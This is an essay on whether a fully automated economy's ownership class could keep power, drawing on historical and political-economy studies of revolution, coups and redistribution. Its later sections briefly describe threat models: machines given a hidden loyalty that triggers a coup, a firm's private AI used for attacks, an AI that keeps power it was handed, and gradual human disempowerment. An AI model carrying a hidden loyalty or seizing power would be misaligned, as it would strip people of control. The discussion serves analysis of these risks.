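Cash is the easiest form of support to withdraw. A government can end a basic income in one budget, or cut off one troublesome person by closing an account. It can also let the payment shrink relative to the economy without a vote to cut it. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed sum soon becomes irrelevant in a growing economy. With growth of 10 per cent a year, a payment worth 10 per cent of output would be worth 1 per cent after 24 years. It would still buy as much soap, but much less land. Growiec and colleagues would link the payment to total income from capital, but they expect the owners of capital to lobby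 against the link.

Services such as hospitals and schools are harder to take away, at least while people run them. Closing a hospital angers a whole town, and its staff will fight to keep it open. A hospital run by machines would have no staff to protest, and it could turn away one patient as easily as a bank closes one account, which would give the rulers a means of control.

Growiec and colleagues prefer *universal basic capital*, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital. In one proposal they describe, large firms would have to give some of their shares to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. The payments would grow with the capital stock, so nobody would need to fight for an annual increase. A tax of 100 per cent on capital income, shared equally, would produce the same incomes as equal ownership, but a few people would still own the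 machines. Growiec and colleagues suspect that these owners would hide their wealth or move it abroad, making inequality worse than under shared ownership, though they call this speculative.

Taking shares back would mean openly confiscating property, and people whose own wealth consists of shares might hesitate to set that precedent. But Growiec and colleagues add that holders must not be able to sell or accumulate these shares, or the scheme would stop reducing inequality. Whoever runs the register that enforces this rule could also freeze a person's holding. If the shares carried no votes, holders would also depend on whatever dividend the fund's managers chose to pay. Shares are safer than cash, but much of that safety depends on who controls the fund.

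Such an arrangement has already come under pressure at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Alexander recounts that its investors could originally earn at most a hundred times what they put in, and any further profit was to go to a nonprofit. He thinks this money may have been meant to pay the public a basic income. In late 2024, well before any such profits existed, OpenAI announced plans to replace this structure, and one investor welcomed the prospect of unlimited returns.

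### Whether comfort would be enough

Making everyone comfortable would reduce inequality very little. In Trammell and Patel's illustration, sharing 1 per cent of income equally would lower the income Gini only from 0.95 to 0.94. To lower it to the present US level of 0.42, the government would have to share about 56 per cent.

Some people would object to such a society however well it treated them. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues, has the state fund a "Citizen's Dividend" by selling permits to build robots and computers. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a reply from July 2026, ranks that future among the best 5 per cent of those its author expects. The author would be grateful to live in it but refuses to accept that the distribution of wealth from before advanced AI should last indefinitely.

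Mobility may matter even more than the size of the gap between rich and poor. According to *Rising inequality is not balanced by intergenerational mobility* (Beckfield, 2019), surveys suggest that American adults accept inequality if mobility balances it. Many don't mind a doctor earning ten or twenty times as much as a janitor as long as the janitor's son can become a doctor, but full automation would eliminate that career.

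It would also close the route by which well-paid people now become owners. *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026) describes a class of Americans who are in the top tenth for both earnings from work and income from capital. They make up about 3 per cent of the population, compared with less than 1 per cent in Mexico, where the rich mostly don't live on salaries and successful doctors don't own enough to count as major capitalists. The essay's Italian edition, *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026), explains that this class is so secure because its salaries make up for a bad year on the stock market and its investments make up for a lost job. It also reports that 60 per cent of US households have negligible income from capital. If machines took over paid work, the first group would lose its salaries but keep its shares, while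 most of those households would have only what the owners or the state gave them.

Milanović and Gilman link the rise of this class since the 1980s to falling mobility between generations, but the evidence on mobility is mixed. *Has class mobility in America really changed*, from the Harris School of Public Policy, describes research that found no decline in the share of people who end up in a different occupational class from their parents. Growth in professional jobs now moves fewer people upward, but more people change class by competing for existing jobs. Both kinds of movement depend on jobs, so the finding gives little reason to expect mobility to survive full automation.

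Alexander argues that people could move up by saving. If investments grew a thousandfold in a year, someone who saved $25,000 of a basic income would have $25 million a year later. But a billionaire would have a trillion dollars, and would still be 40,000 times richer. Saving would make some ordinary people much richer than others, but it wouldn't bring any of them closer to the owners.

His answer on status is better. People mostly compare themselves with those they meet, and the very rich might live so far away, perhaps even on other planets, that hardly anyone would meet them. Quah (2020) also offers some evidence that the gap itself matters less than people think, finding that people's own well-being, and where they expect it to go, matter more for political upheaval than inequality does. In over 80 per cent of the economies where inequality had risen since 2000, the average income of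 the poorer half had risen too. However, Monroe (2026), in *The U.S. public is angry about economic conditions*, suggests that middle-class Americans may feel they are falling behind because they are falling further from the top. That might explain why they are unhappy, but it would take much more to explain a revolution.

Quah's finding favours the provision argument over the model of Acemoglu and colleagues. But it comes from societies where most people still worked for a living, and it supports only payments that people expect to keep up with their needs. A basic income that stayed frozen while rents soared would not meet that condition. Even generous payments might not meet people's needs in the first years of automation. The economist David Autor told Mounk, in *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, that the surge of Chinese imports into the United States showed how badly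 the rapid loss of career jobs can scar people. The grandchildren of people who lost careers to automation might mind much less, since they would never have expected careers.

Losing a say in government, by contrast, would be dangerous even for people who didn't miss it. They might let their right to vote lapse while the payments were generous, and realize they needed it only when the owners' heirs decided to pay less.

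## The view that the majority would force a change

Some writers expect the majority to end an automated class society, because even comfortable people might object to owners they cannot remove, and they would vastly outnumber those owners. People could revolt, which means breaking the law and defeating or winning over whoever enforces it. Or they could reform the society through elections, parliaments and courts, for instance by voting to give everyone a share in the machines.

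The best-known warning of revolt came from Nick Hanauer, a very rich Seattle investor. In *The Pitchforks Are Coming… For Us Plutocrats* (2014), he told other rich people that extreme inequality ends in either a police state or an uprising, and that an uprising would take them by surprise. His remedy was higher wages, which would not help people without jobs. He also concedes that a police state is possible, which is roughly what Smith expects. But surprise does favour the rebels, because people hide their anger while it is dangerous to show it, so owners may not know how close they are to a revolt. Owners would have to judge that risk correctly every year, because a single successful revolt would be enough to end their rule.

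The case for reform starts from owners' dependence on the law. Courts decide what a share entitles its holder to, and parliaments decide how much of the dividend the holder may keep. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, similarly objected in June 2026 that law, rights and democracy do not simply follow ownership. Countries with private ownership already differ a good deal in how much they share. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) compares the United States, the United Kingdom and Finland in 2019. Before taxes and benefits, all three had a Gini coefficient of about 0.51, on a measure that counts many pensioners as having almost no income. After taxes and benefits, it was 0.40 in the United States, 0.37 in the United Kingdom and 0.27 in Finland.

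Some American politicians have also started to talk about sharing ownership. According to ZNetwork's *AI Populism Could Redeem the AI Transition*, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order in May 2026 telling the state to explore worker ownership and universal basic capital, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax on AI. But Newsom's order is still far from giving people shares, and the industry has a growing motive to resist. *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) links the concentration of capital in AI to a stronger interest in regulatory capture, or getting regulators to serve the firms they oversee.

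In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti also thinks that owning the machines does not determine who has power, but he draws a bleaker conclusion. He imagines generals and members of Congress replacing the shareholders of an AI-run arms maker. The machines keep building missiles, now under the new group's control, and he doubts that a dispossessed underclass would rise up to stop this.

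### Why rulers gave away the vote

The main historical evidence that a majority can make a ruling class share power comes from nineteenth-century Europe. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes then rose from 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to 19 per cent in 1927. Income inequality in England and Wales, measured by the Gini coefficient, rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871, then fell to 0.44 by 1901, partly because more workers had acquired skills. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elite extended the vote, though it was likely to cost them a lot of money, because they feared a revolution and the poor would not have believed any other offer.

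In their model, a small elite starts with all the political power, and the poor majority can take it only by revolution. Usually, the poor would lose more from a revolution than they could gain. Occasionally they can organise, and then a revolution becomes worthwhile. The elite can respond by taxing itself and giving the poor the money. But the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes, because the elite will still be in charge and will no longer have a reason to pay. If the elite gives them the vote instead, they can set the taxes themselves, even when there is no threat of revolution.

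Suppose four people in five are poor and earn 10 a year, while the rich earn 110, so the average income is 30. If taxes went above 25 per cent, people would move their capital into activities the state cannot tax, so 25 per cent is the most anyone would choose. If that tax were shared out equally, each poor person would end up with 15 a year. A revolution would destroy about 65 per cent of the economy and leave each poor person with about 13 a year. The poor would therefore prefer democracy with this tax to revolution, and revolution to the present order.

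A promise to pay the full tax whenever revolution threatens is worth the same to a poor person as a steady income of

10 + 5 × [1 − 0.9 × (1 − q)]

where q is the chance in any year that the poor could revolt, and 0.9 is what they think a payment next year is worth compared with one now. If the chance comes once in twenty years, the promise is worth only 10.7 a year. The poor would rather revolt, so the elite has to give them the vote. If it comes in four years out of five, the promise is worth 14.1 and the poor accept it.

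A majority that is always able to threaten revolution may get money without getting the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state in the 1880s without extending the vote. Workers could expect the payments to continue because the socialists would still be a threat the following year.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) sets out a simpler version of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory and adds a case in which the elite and the poor can make a binding agreement about taxes and payments. In that case the elite never gives up power, however strong the threat, because it does better by bargaining over money. If the owners of machines could commit themselves to such an agreement, they might likewise offer everyone a guaranteed income and keep political control.

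### Revolutions next door

This theory is hard to test because nobody can observe a threat directly, and riots in a country may have the same causes as its reforms. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, avoid this problem by studying revolutions in other countries. News of a revolution abroad encourages rebels at home and frightens their rulers. Some people at the time thought the French revolution of July 1830 had prompted electoral reform in Britain. Lord Grey, who introduced the reform bill, said, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow".

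Aidt and Jensen recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and used the 16 major ones in their main tests. For each of 12 Western European countries, they counted the revolutions elsewhere in each year. In some versions they gave more weight to revolutions nearby or in countries with a related language. They compared this count with the percentage of men who could vote, allowing for income, schooling, urbanisation, war and lasting differences between countries.

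One extra revolution elsewhere was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. With an extra revolution every year, the rise would eventually have reached about 30 points. In a separate test of timing, an extra revolution raised the odds of a major voting reform in the same year by 75 per cent. The effect was stronger in countries closer to the revolution. It also appeared when Aidt and Jensen used the previous year's revolutions, which makes it less likely that the reforms caused the revolutions.

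Liberal ideas might have caused both. Aidt and Jensen tried to rule this out by controlling for changes common to all countries and for the number of prominent liberal writers in each. Unmeasured factors would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the measured ones to explain away the whole result. That makes the result fairly strong for a study of this kind, though it comes from only a dozen countries that constantly influenced one another.

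The most worrying finding for an automated society is that revolutions abroad did less to extend the vote in countries with more unequal incomes. The theory predicts this because the rich in those countries had more to lose from letting the poor vote. But the test covers only Gini coefficients from 0.47 to 0.56, so it cannot show what would happen at the 0.95 that Trammell and Patel imagine.

In Aidt and Jensen's version of the theory, the elite can also use force. It extends the vote only if crushing the threat would cost more than it would lose under democracy from then on. In the example above, a rich person would lose 20 a year under democracy. At the same discount rate, that loss is worth 200 today, so repression would have to cost each rich person almost two years' income before they preferred to share power. Automation would make the elite less likely to extend the vote, because it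 would lower the cost of repression and raise the elite's losses under democracy, for the reasons Garfinkel gives.

The economist Roger Congleton objects that nearly all these reforms passed under existing constitutional rules, and that many large demonstrations had no obvious effect. Aidt, Leon and colleagues quote his objection in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, but their own work on Britain suggests that revolt and reform can work together. English farm labourers revolted in the Swing Riots between the elections of 1830 and 1831. The riots could influence reform because Britain already had an elected parliament, and places close to the riots became more likely to elect politicians who favoured reform. Aidt and colleagues estimate that without the riots, the two parties that supported reform would not have won the majority that passed the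 Reform Act of 1832.

They find a similar pattern in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, where riots caused by drought raised the probability of democratic change by 16.7 percentage points. They think such shocks lead to reform only in countries already close to it. Winning the vote also seems to have brought the majority some material benefit. Aidt finds in *Democratization and the Size of Government* that in Western Europe between 1820 and 1913, public spending per head was higher where more people could vote, though the effect differed a lot between countries.

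All these people lived in economies that still needed their work. The Danish king gave way in 1848 to a crowd outside his palace, so rulers can evidently fear people for reasons other than strikes. But he would have needed soldiers to clear the square, and they might have refused.

### A threat that nobody carries out

A threat of revolution can shape policy even if no revolution ever happens. In Ova's model, an elite chooses how much to redistribute, and everyone else either accepts this or revolts. The elite pays just enough to prevent a revolt, so the threat of one determines the size of every payment. The majority in a calm automated society might therefore have a good deal of power or none. An outsider could tell which only by checking whether the owners paid more when unrest became more likely.

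The model offers the majority little reassurance, because the elite pays only as much as it needs to prevent a revolt. If better surveillance halved the chance that a revolt would succeed, the elite could cut the payments and still be safe.

Ova also estimates how long people stay willing to revolt after their living standards fall. They judge their lives against what they are used to, so a sudden loss makes them readier to take risks, but they slowly get used to having less. The dangerous period lasts

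h × log₂(Δ/ε)

years, where Δ is the size of the loss, ε is the smallest loss that could provoke a revolt, and h is the time people take to get used to half of it. Research on happiness puts h between 1.4 and 3.1 years. If a loss is eight times the minimum, people need three of these periods to get used to it, which gives a window of about four to nine years. If living standards fall slowly enough, the window never opens.

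This would favour patient owners. If machines took over one occupation at a time for thirty years, only a small part of the population would be newly desperate in any year. Freezing a basic income would also be much safer for owners than halving it overnight. However, Ova admits that the estimate depends on the assumption that people lose the will to revolt as fast as they get used to a lower income. That is doubtful for people who can't afford food, since they do not get used to hunger in three years.

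Ova also concedes a larger problem. A model in which the elite always pays the right amount cannot explain why revolutions happen. In Aidt and Jensen's version, nobody knows for certain whether a revolt would succeed, so rulers sometimes gamble on doing nothing and lose. Owners of an automated society might know far more about their subjects than any king did, which would make such mistakes rarer. But over decades they would still have many chances to make one.

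### Who would revolt, and why

The gap between rich and poor is a weak predictor of whether people will fight. *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) and *Greed and Grievance in Civil War* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2004) found no clear link between a country's income inequality and its risk of civil war. Acemoglu and Robinson cite earlier studies of a wider range of unrest that did link inequality to political instability, and income figures for poor countries at war are often little better than guesses. The null results therefore do not prove that inequality is harmless, but they make it hard to argue that a Gini of 0.95 would cause a revolution by itself.

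Researchers have found a stronger link when they compare ethnic groups. In *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War* (2011), Lars-Erik Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch combined maps of where groups live with estimates of local wealth, and found that groups much richer or much poorer than the national average were more likely to fight the state. Members of an ethnic group often share a language, a territory and leaders, which makes it easier to organise. People without shares in the machines would have much less in common. A ruling class that came mostly from one region or ethnic group would therefore be in more danger than one that came from everywhere, even if it was no richer.

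People may also fight over a particular loss that they can blame on a machine. In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to find out which English and Welsh parishes had threshing machines before the Swing Riots. Parishes with the machines were much more likely to riot, and the link was even stronger for attacks on machines. The machines were mainly useful for wheat, and soil suited to wheat also predicted unrest, which suggests that the machines helped cause the riots. But these labourers had just lost work they depended on, so their riots are evidence about the years when machines are taking people's jobs, and much weaker evidence about people whose parents never had jobs.

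The labourers also gained little from the reform they helped bring about, since the 1832 Act did not give them the vote. Aidt and Jensen point out that a small extension of the vote could stop a revolution if it satisfied radicals and middle-class liberals, because they were the people likely to lead it. The owners of an automated society might stop a revolution in a similar way, by buying off a few thousand capable organisers.

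Peter Turchin, who studies the causes of political breakdown, argues that angry masses do not make revolutions without *counter-elites*, educated people who have broken with the ruling group and know how to organise. When ChatGPT was new, he predicted that AI would create many more of them by taking the careers that graduates had trained for. He expects there to be far too many to buy off. He worries most about lawyers, since Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all had legal training. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per thousand people in 1970 and 4 by 2010.

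We can't tell from a list of lawyers who led revolutions how often a surplus of lawyers leads to one. Displaced lawyers might push for reform instead, since they are unusually well equipped to bring court cases and win elections. When a reader asked Turchin whether someone who wanted to tax the rich could still gain power lawfully in the United States, he replied that it had happened in the Progressive and New Deal eras. The danger would also fade, because a society that no longer employed lawyers would soon stop training them. Turchin expects the shock to last perhaps a decade, and if he is right, the majority will have its best leaders at about the time it is losing its jobs.

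### Bargaining before the leverage goes

If owners share only because they have to, the majority should get what it wants while owners still have to share. In *How AI Fires Democracy*, okdalto argues that the time before AI fully replaces people may be their last chance to negotiate over who owns the technology and how to distribute the wealth.

People have the most leverage while their work is still needed, but they feel little need to use it then. American workers still receive more than half of what businesses produce, and most of them have jobs. Many fear that AI will take those jobs, but according to *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences*, a majority seem optimistic about its overall effect. By the time most people had lost their jobs and wanted to strike, a strike would no longer hurt anyone because production wouldn't depend on their work.

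They would also need to win something that lasted after their leverage was gone. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that an elite cannot take the vote back once it has granted it. If it can, the vote is no more secure than a promise of money. Suppose the poor in the earlier example have one chance to revolt and know they will never get another. The vote raises their income from 10 to 15 until the elite cancels it. It would have to last at least nine years to be worth more to them than a revolution. If automation had eliminated their wages in the meantime, so that losing the vote left them with nothing, it would have to last at least twenty years.

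People who did not expect the arrangement to last for decades would have reason to revolt at once, while they still could. The transition to full automation could therefore be more violent than any later period. Owners would have a strong reason to offer terms people could trust, but also to automate the police before anyone noticed how much was at stake.

Rights may survive the conditions that produced them. All 27 countries that one dataset counts as democracies in 1920 were also democracies in 2020, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. The Academy suggests that people build parties and trade unions around a democracy and then fight to keep them, and that the majority has more control over the army than it had before democracy. Fear of revolution also doesn't explain every extension of the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think that changing values, competition within the elite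 and pressure from the middle class probably contributed, especially to votes for women. Pensioners keep their benefits today although few of them could strike or revolt, but they have working children who vote and expect to grow old themselves.

The comparison between 1920 and 2020 also leaves out the years in between. Aidt and Jensen list Italy, Austria, Spain, Portugal and Germany as countries where democracy suffered reversals between the wars, when their economies still depended on workers. The Academy describes other research by Acemoglu and Robinson on countries, particularly in twentieth-century Latin America, where elites overthrew new democracies to regain power. Full automation would weaken the defences that the Academy mentions, because trade unions would have no workers to organise and control of the army would offer little protection if its machines obeyed a few commanders.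 A majority that still had leverage could use it to put elected officials in charge of automated forces and keep enough people in the chain of command to refuse an order to cancel an election.

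## The view that the ruling group would break apart or lose control

Aristotle thought oligarchies were more prone to revolution than democracies, because oligarchs can fall out with one another as well as with the people. The rulers of an automated class society might also lose control of the machines that kept them in power. Either danger could end their rule even if the majority never rebelled or won an election.

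### How dictators lose office

The best evidence about rivalry comes from dictatorships. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik studied dictators who lost power between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or handed over power through an election, a vote of a ruling body or inheritance. He could determine how 303 of the remaining 316 fell. Members of the ruler's own inner circle, government or security forces removed 205, or 68 per cent. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

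Roughly two thirds of the dictators of this period fell in one of these ways, so insiders removed somewhat under half of all dictators. The count may also understate the role of crowds, because officers sometimes depose a ruler after protests have made him a liability. Even in Romania in 1989, Svolik's main example of a popular uprising, protesters succeeded after the army refused to keep using force against them.

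A coup usually replaces the ruler but leaves the same class in power. After Leonid Brezhnev ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for another 27 years. Svolik's figures are therefore good evidence that the owners of an automated country would fight over who ruled it, but much weaker evidence that everyone else would gain from the fight.

### Why allies struggle to share power

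Dictators rarely have enough resources to rule alone, so they depend on allies such as generals, party leaders and rich families. A dictator can promise his allies a share of power, but no court can enforce the promise, and either side can resort to violence. According to Svolik, the allies' only real protection is the threat to overthrow him.

The allies' threat to rebel is weak when nobody knows whether a rebellion would work. Suppose an ally receives 10 a year from the regime. A rebellion has an 80 per cent chance of securing that income for good, and if it fails he loses everything. Rebelling would give him 8 a year on average, so he will accept a cut to 8.5. If the ruler spends the savings on guards who reduce the rebels' chances to 70 per cent, that lets him cut the ally's income to 7.5. After a few more rounds, the allies can no longer stop him.

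Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten them, from established autocrats, who have escaped their allies' control. He expects few rulers to become established, but those who do can last for decades. Established autocrats such as Fidel Castro, Stalin, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi were not overthrown by their inner circles. Castro retired after ruling Cuba for half a century, Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign army brought down Hussein, and an uprising brought down Qaddafi.

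Machines could make this kind of autocracy much more common. Human guards can join a plot, so a ruler who hires more of them also adds potential plotters. If he could buy machine guards that obeyed only him, each purchase would weaken his allies without giving them anyone new to recruit. In the country of fifty million described at the start, the fifty thousand households that own the factories might then keep them only as long as he allowed it.

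Some ruling groups have held together and kept control, as Venice's closed oligarchy did for centuries. Svolik argues that committees and ruling councils help because regular meetings under known rules let allies see what the ruler is doing. They can then spot an attempt to take more power and are less likely to start a coup over a false rumour. He thinks such bodies have worked this way in China since Jiang Zemin's leadership. Automated armies could make power-sharing even easier, since every owner could read a log of every order. But the log would protect the owners only if they could punish a ruler who broke the rules. If he already commanded all the armed machines, he could take their property even though the log recorded it.

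### One army to seize

A coup plotter today has to recruit officers, any of whom might report him, and hope that the remaining units don't fight back. Once machines have replaced those officers, far fewer people can betray the ruler, but any of them who gains command of the machines gets the whole army at once.

Suppose that 200 people in a conventional regime could attempt a coup, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying in any year. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 18 per cent a year. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, because most of the army stays loyal, the ruler has a 0.9 per cent chance of losing power each year. Now suppose that only five people could attempt a coup against an automated regime, each with the same chance of trying, but that every attempt succeeds. The ruler's risk is then 0.5 per cent a year, so it has fallen by less than half even though the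 number of people who could attempt a coup has fallen from 200 to five.

A coup could come from the minister who commands the machines or the head of the company that builds them. An engineer could also give the machines a hidden loyalty before delivery. Every copy would share it, and inspectors might find nothing wrong because the machines would behave normally until the coup. A company that kept its most capable AI system to itself could use it to plan an attack or break into its rivals' systems before those rivals had anything comparable. The plotters would also take a risk, because they would have to trust that system with enough power to overthrow a government, and it might keep that power.

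Owners could try to divide control of the army. If five of them held keys and any three could command it, no single owner could seize it. But three could combine to rob the other two, and would hold back only if each feared being the next victim. If the army needed all five keys, one stubborn or missing owner could leave the country undefended. Giving each owner a separate army would avoid both problems but make civil war possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the most advanced AI. Such measures would have to come early, since an owner already far ahead would have little reason to accept them.

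Very rich people might not bother to fight, because someone who already had everything she wanted would gain little from taking her neighbour's robots. Fear could still make her attack. Suppose she values her own fortune at 100 and her rival's would add only 1. If an attack had a 10 per cent chance of failing and leaving her with nothing, its expected value would be 90.9, compared with 100 for peace. But if she thought her rival had more than a 9.1 per cent chance of ruining her first, attacking would be the better choice. Abundance would therefore remove much of the greed from politics, but owners would also need some way to reassure one another.

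### After the founder dies

Planning for succession is dangerous even for an established autocrat. If he names an heir, the heir has a reason to take power before he dies, but if he names no one, his allies are more likely to fight over who replaces him.

Svolik describes how Hafez al-Asad, who came to power in Syria in 1970, arranged his succession. He groomed his son Basil, but Basil died in a car accident in 1994. Asad then called home a younger son, Bashar, an eye doctor training in London. He spent his last years eliminating possible challengers and assembling a coalition of old comrades, businessmen and party officials behind Bashar, who became president in 2000. The family held power for 54 years, until rebels overthrew Bashar in December 2024. A ruler with an automated army might need much less preparation, because he could instruct the machines to obey his heir when he died.

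A founder might not even need an heir to preserve the system he set up. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do practically any mental work a person can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI could preserve a detailed statement of someone's aims perfectly, and that institutions run by AGI could competently pursue those aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They call this lock-in. After the founder died, his machines could keep paying the same families and excluding everyone else, even if his grandchildren wanted something different.

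Storing the aims is probably the easy part, because computers can compare copies and repair the ones that differ. A single copy with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong each year has a 26 per cent chance of going wrong within thirty years. If computers keep three copies and restore the majority version every year, the chance falls to about 0.9 per cent, and with five copies to about 0.03 per cent. These figures assume that errors occur independently in each copy. Keeping more copies would not protect against a flaw in the original or an insider who could alter every copy.

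The harder requirement is that the machines pursue the stored aims in circumstances the founder never imagined. He would also have to decide who could change his instructions. His heirs might abandon his aims within a year of his death if they had that power, but if nobody had it, mistakes could not be corrected. For example, a rule about who owned the coal mines might still be in force long after coal was worthless. The machines would also have to be strong enough to resist foreign states and rebels.

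Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in would be feasible, but that doesn't show that a ruler would want it and implement it correctly. *Weak point in "most important century"*, an essay on lock-in for billions of years, acknowledges that lock-in is one of the weakest parts of the argument for the overwhelming importance of this century. The original discussion of lock-in had no in-depth technical report to support it, though it linked to informal notes by Jess Riedel, a physicist who also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-In*. But an order that only had to last for decades would need much less. If obedient machines could keep it in place through one or two successions, they would remove one of the main reasons to expect it to fall.

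### Keeping the shares and losing control

Owners could also lose their power while keeping all their property, as much of Europe's landed aristocracy did. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats dominated politics and owned most of the capital, which was mainly farmland. Within one or two centuries they had become minor figures, in many countries without being overthrown. This happened even though factories, canals and railways needed enormous investments, which should have put the people with the most capital in the best position to own them.

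Factories earned much more than farms, and a factory owner could start with a small loan and keep reinvesting the profits. Landowners knew what a field would yield but had little idea what a factory on the same site could earn, so industrialists kept most of the gain. Landowners also could not buy a share of every new business, because some of the firms that grew most needed little outside money. Shareholders have a similar problem today, because managers know far more about their company than investors do. That gap would widen if AI systems ran the company faster than any investor could follow.

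Small losses of this kind add up, and the original owners could lose control of the economy even as they grow richer. If the economy's capital grows by 10 per cent a year and theirs grows by 8 per cent, they will be ten times richer after thirty years, but their share of the total will have fallen from 100 to 58 per cent. After a century it will be 16 per cent.

In the nineteenth century, other people gained what the aristocracy lost and became a new class of owners. AI systems could become the next such class only if they could keep what they earned. If human owners prevented that, the same process would replace some rich people with others, and the class order could survive. An order that declined as slowly as the aristocracy did would also last for decades. It might decline much faster if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, AI compressed a century of technological progress into less than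 a decade. Thirty years could then bring three centuries' worth of new industries, while owners still made decisions at human speed.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any machine rebelling. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because neither can function without human labour and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far. A state that lived mainly on taxes on AI profits, for example, would have little incentive to give its citizens a say.

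Ordinary citizens would feel this first, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to reach all of humanity. A company whose directors reviewed every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide. Companies that grew rich this way could use their money to influence governments and public opinion, and so remove the remaining limits on AI. People would also stop learning work that machines were about to take over. A ruling class would be especially vulnerable to this loss of skills, since its grandchildren might grow up unable to understand the machines or check their output.

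In the mild outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but nearly all economic activity serves purposes they did not choose. In the severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford to live. A class hierarchy might seem stable for decades on the way to either outcome, because its members would still have their titles and a growing income.

The argument is persuasive about incentives, but the version that Kulveit and colleagues published at a machine-learning conference in 2025 is a position paper, which argues for a view rather than reporting measurements. A critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that scenarios of this kind assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. That improvement might be interrupted if a country's owners went to war with one another, since they might destroy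 the factories that made the chips.

Borretti describes a scenario in which generals take over an AI-run arms maker, and expects shareholders to lose power before the state does. Aristocrats at least supplied the army with officers, but the shareholders of a fully automated economy would supply nothing. They would have only a legal claim to profits, which only the state could enforce. Confiscating property now usually harms a country's economy, because people work and invest less when they expect to lose the results. Obedient machines would work just as hard for a new owner, so a government at war would lose little by seizing every factory.

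Borretti accepts that his argument depends on the rich having less political power than many people believe. If owners already ran the state, they would be unlikely to confiscate their own factories. And if generals took the factories, most of the population would notice no difference, because the generals would join the ruling class, which includes whoever controls the machines.

He then argues that the generals would lose control too. A state that had to wake its leaders before responding to an attack would be at a disadvantage against one whose machines responded automatically. Each state would therefore hand over more decisions to machines, until its leaders only chose from options that the machines had drawn up. This is convincing about missile defence, where seconds matter. But a ruler can let machines shoot down missiles without letting them decide whether to start a war or how to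 divide the harvest. The pressure would also be much weaker if one state dominated the world or if the main powers agreed to keep people in charge.

### Whether obedience would be enough

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that people could lose control of the future even if AI systems faithfully followed their operators' goals. This contradicts a natural reply to Kulveit and Borretti, that owners would stay in charge as long as the machines obeyed them. The reply has a precedent in kings, who left most of their work to ministers but stayed in power because they could dismiss them. Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom", the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70 to 80 per cent by 2100. That estimate is one researcher's judgement and covers far more than the fate of a ruling class.

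Competition makes his position plausible. Suppose two equally rich owners have perfectly obedient machines. One insists on approving every investment and earns 8 per cent a year, while the other leaves everything to her machines and earns 12 per cent. After thirty years, the careful owner has only a quarter of their combined wealth. She has lost much of her influence even though no machine disobeyed either owner.

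Still, the richer owner could tell her machines to stop, and the two owners could agree to keep certain decisions for themselves. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a state solves a similar problem by limiting automation on behalf of all the owners. The machines' obedience would therefore protect owners fairly well as long as the owners could cooperate and understand what their machines were doing.

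An automated army would do much less to protect the rulers from each other than from a popular revolt. A perfectly obedient army serves anyone who has the right password, including someone who stole it. Its designers could make it refuse to take part in a coup, but then it would have to judge which orders were legitimate, and it might also refuse to fire on protesters. Rulers who wanted an army that would crush any revolt would have to accept that a rival could turn it on them.

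## The view that the gap between rich and poor regions could not hold

Even if the rulers of rich countries avoided conflict with their own people and generals, other countries would still own few machines. Poor countries have mostly grown richer by selling their people's labor, and full automation would end demand for it. On this view, the gap between rich and poor regions would then widen until disorder in the poor regions spread to the rich ones.

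The political scientist Majid Rafizadeh expects extreme inequality to create pressure for change, because millions of people together have power. This argument is more convincing within a country than between countries, because a poor Kenyan can't vote in an American election or strike at an American factory. The gap between regions would have to create pressure in some other way.

### How poor countries have caught up

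The poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years, according to Trammell and Patel. Economists call this *catch-up growth*. A rich country has to invent better technology to keep growing, while a poor one can import existing machines and methods for use by people who have been producing very little. If a poor country grows by 7 per cent a year and a rich one by 2 per cent, a fifteenfold gap between them closes in about 57 years.

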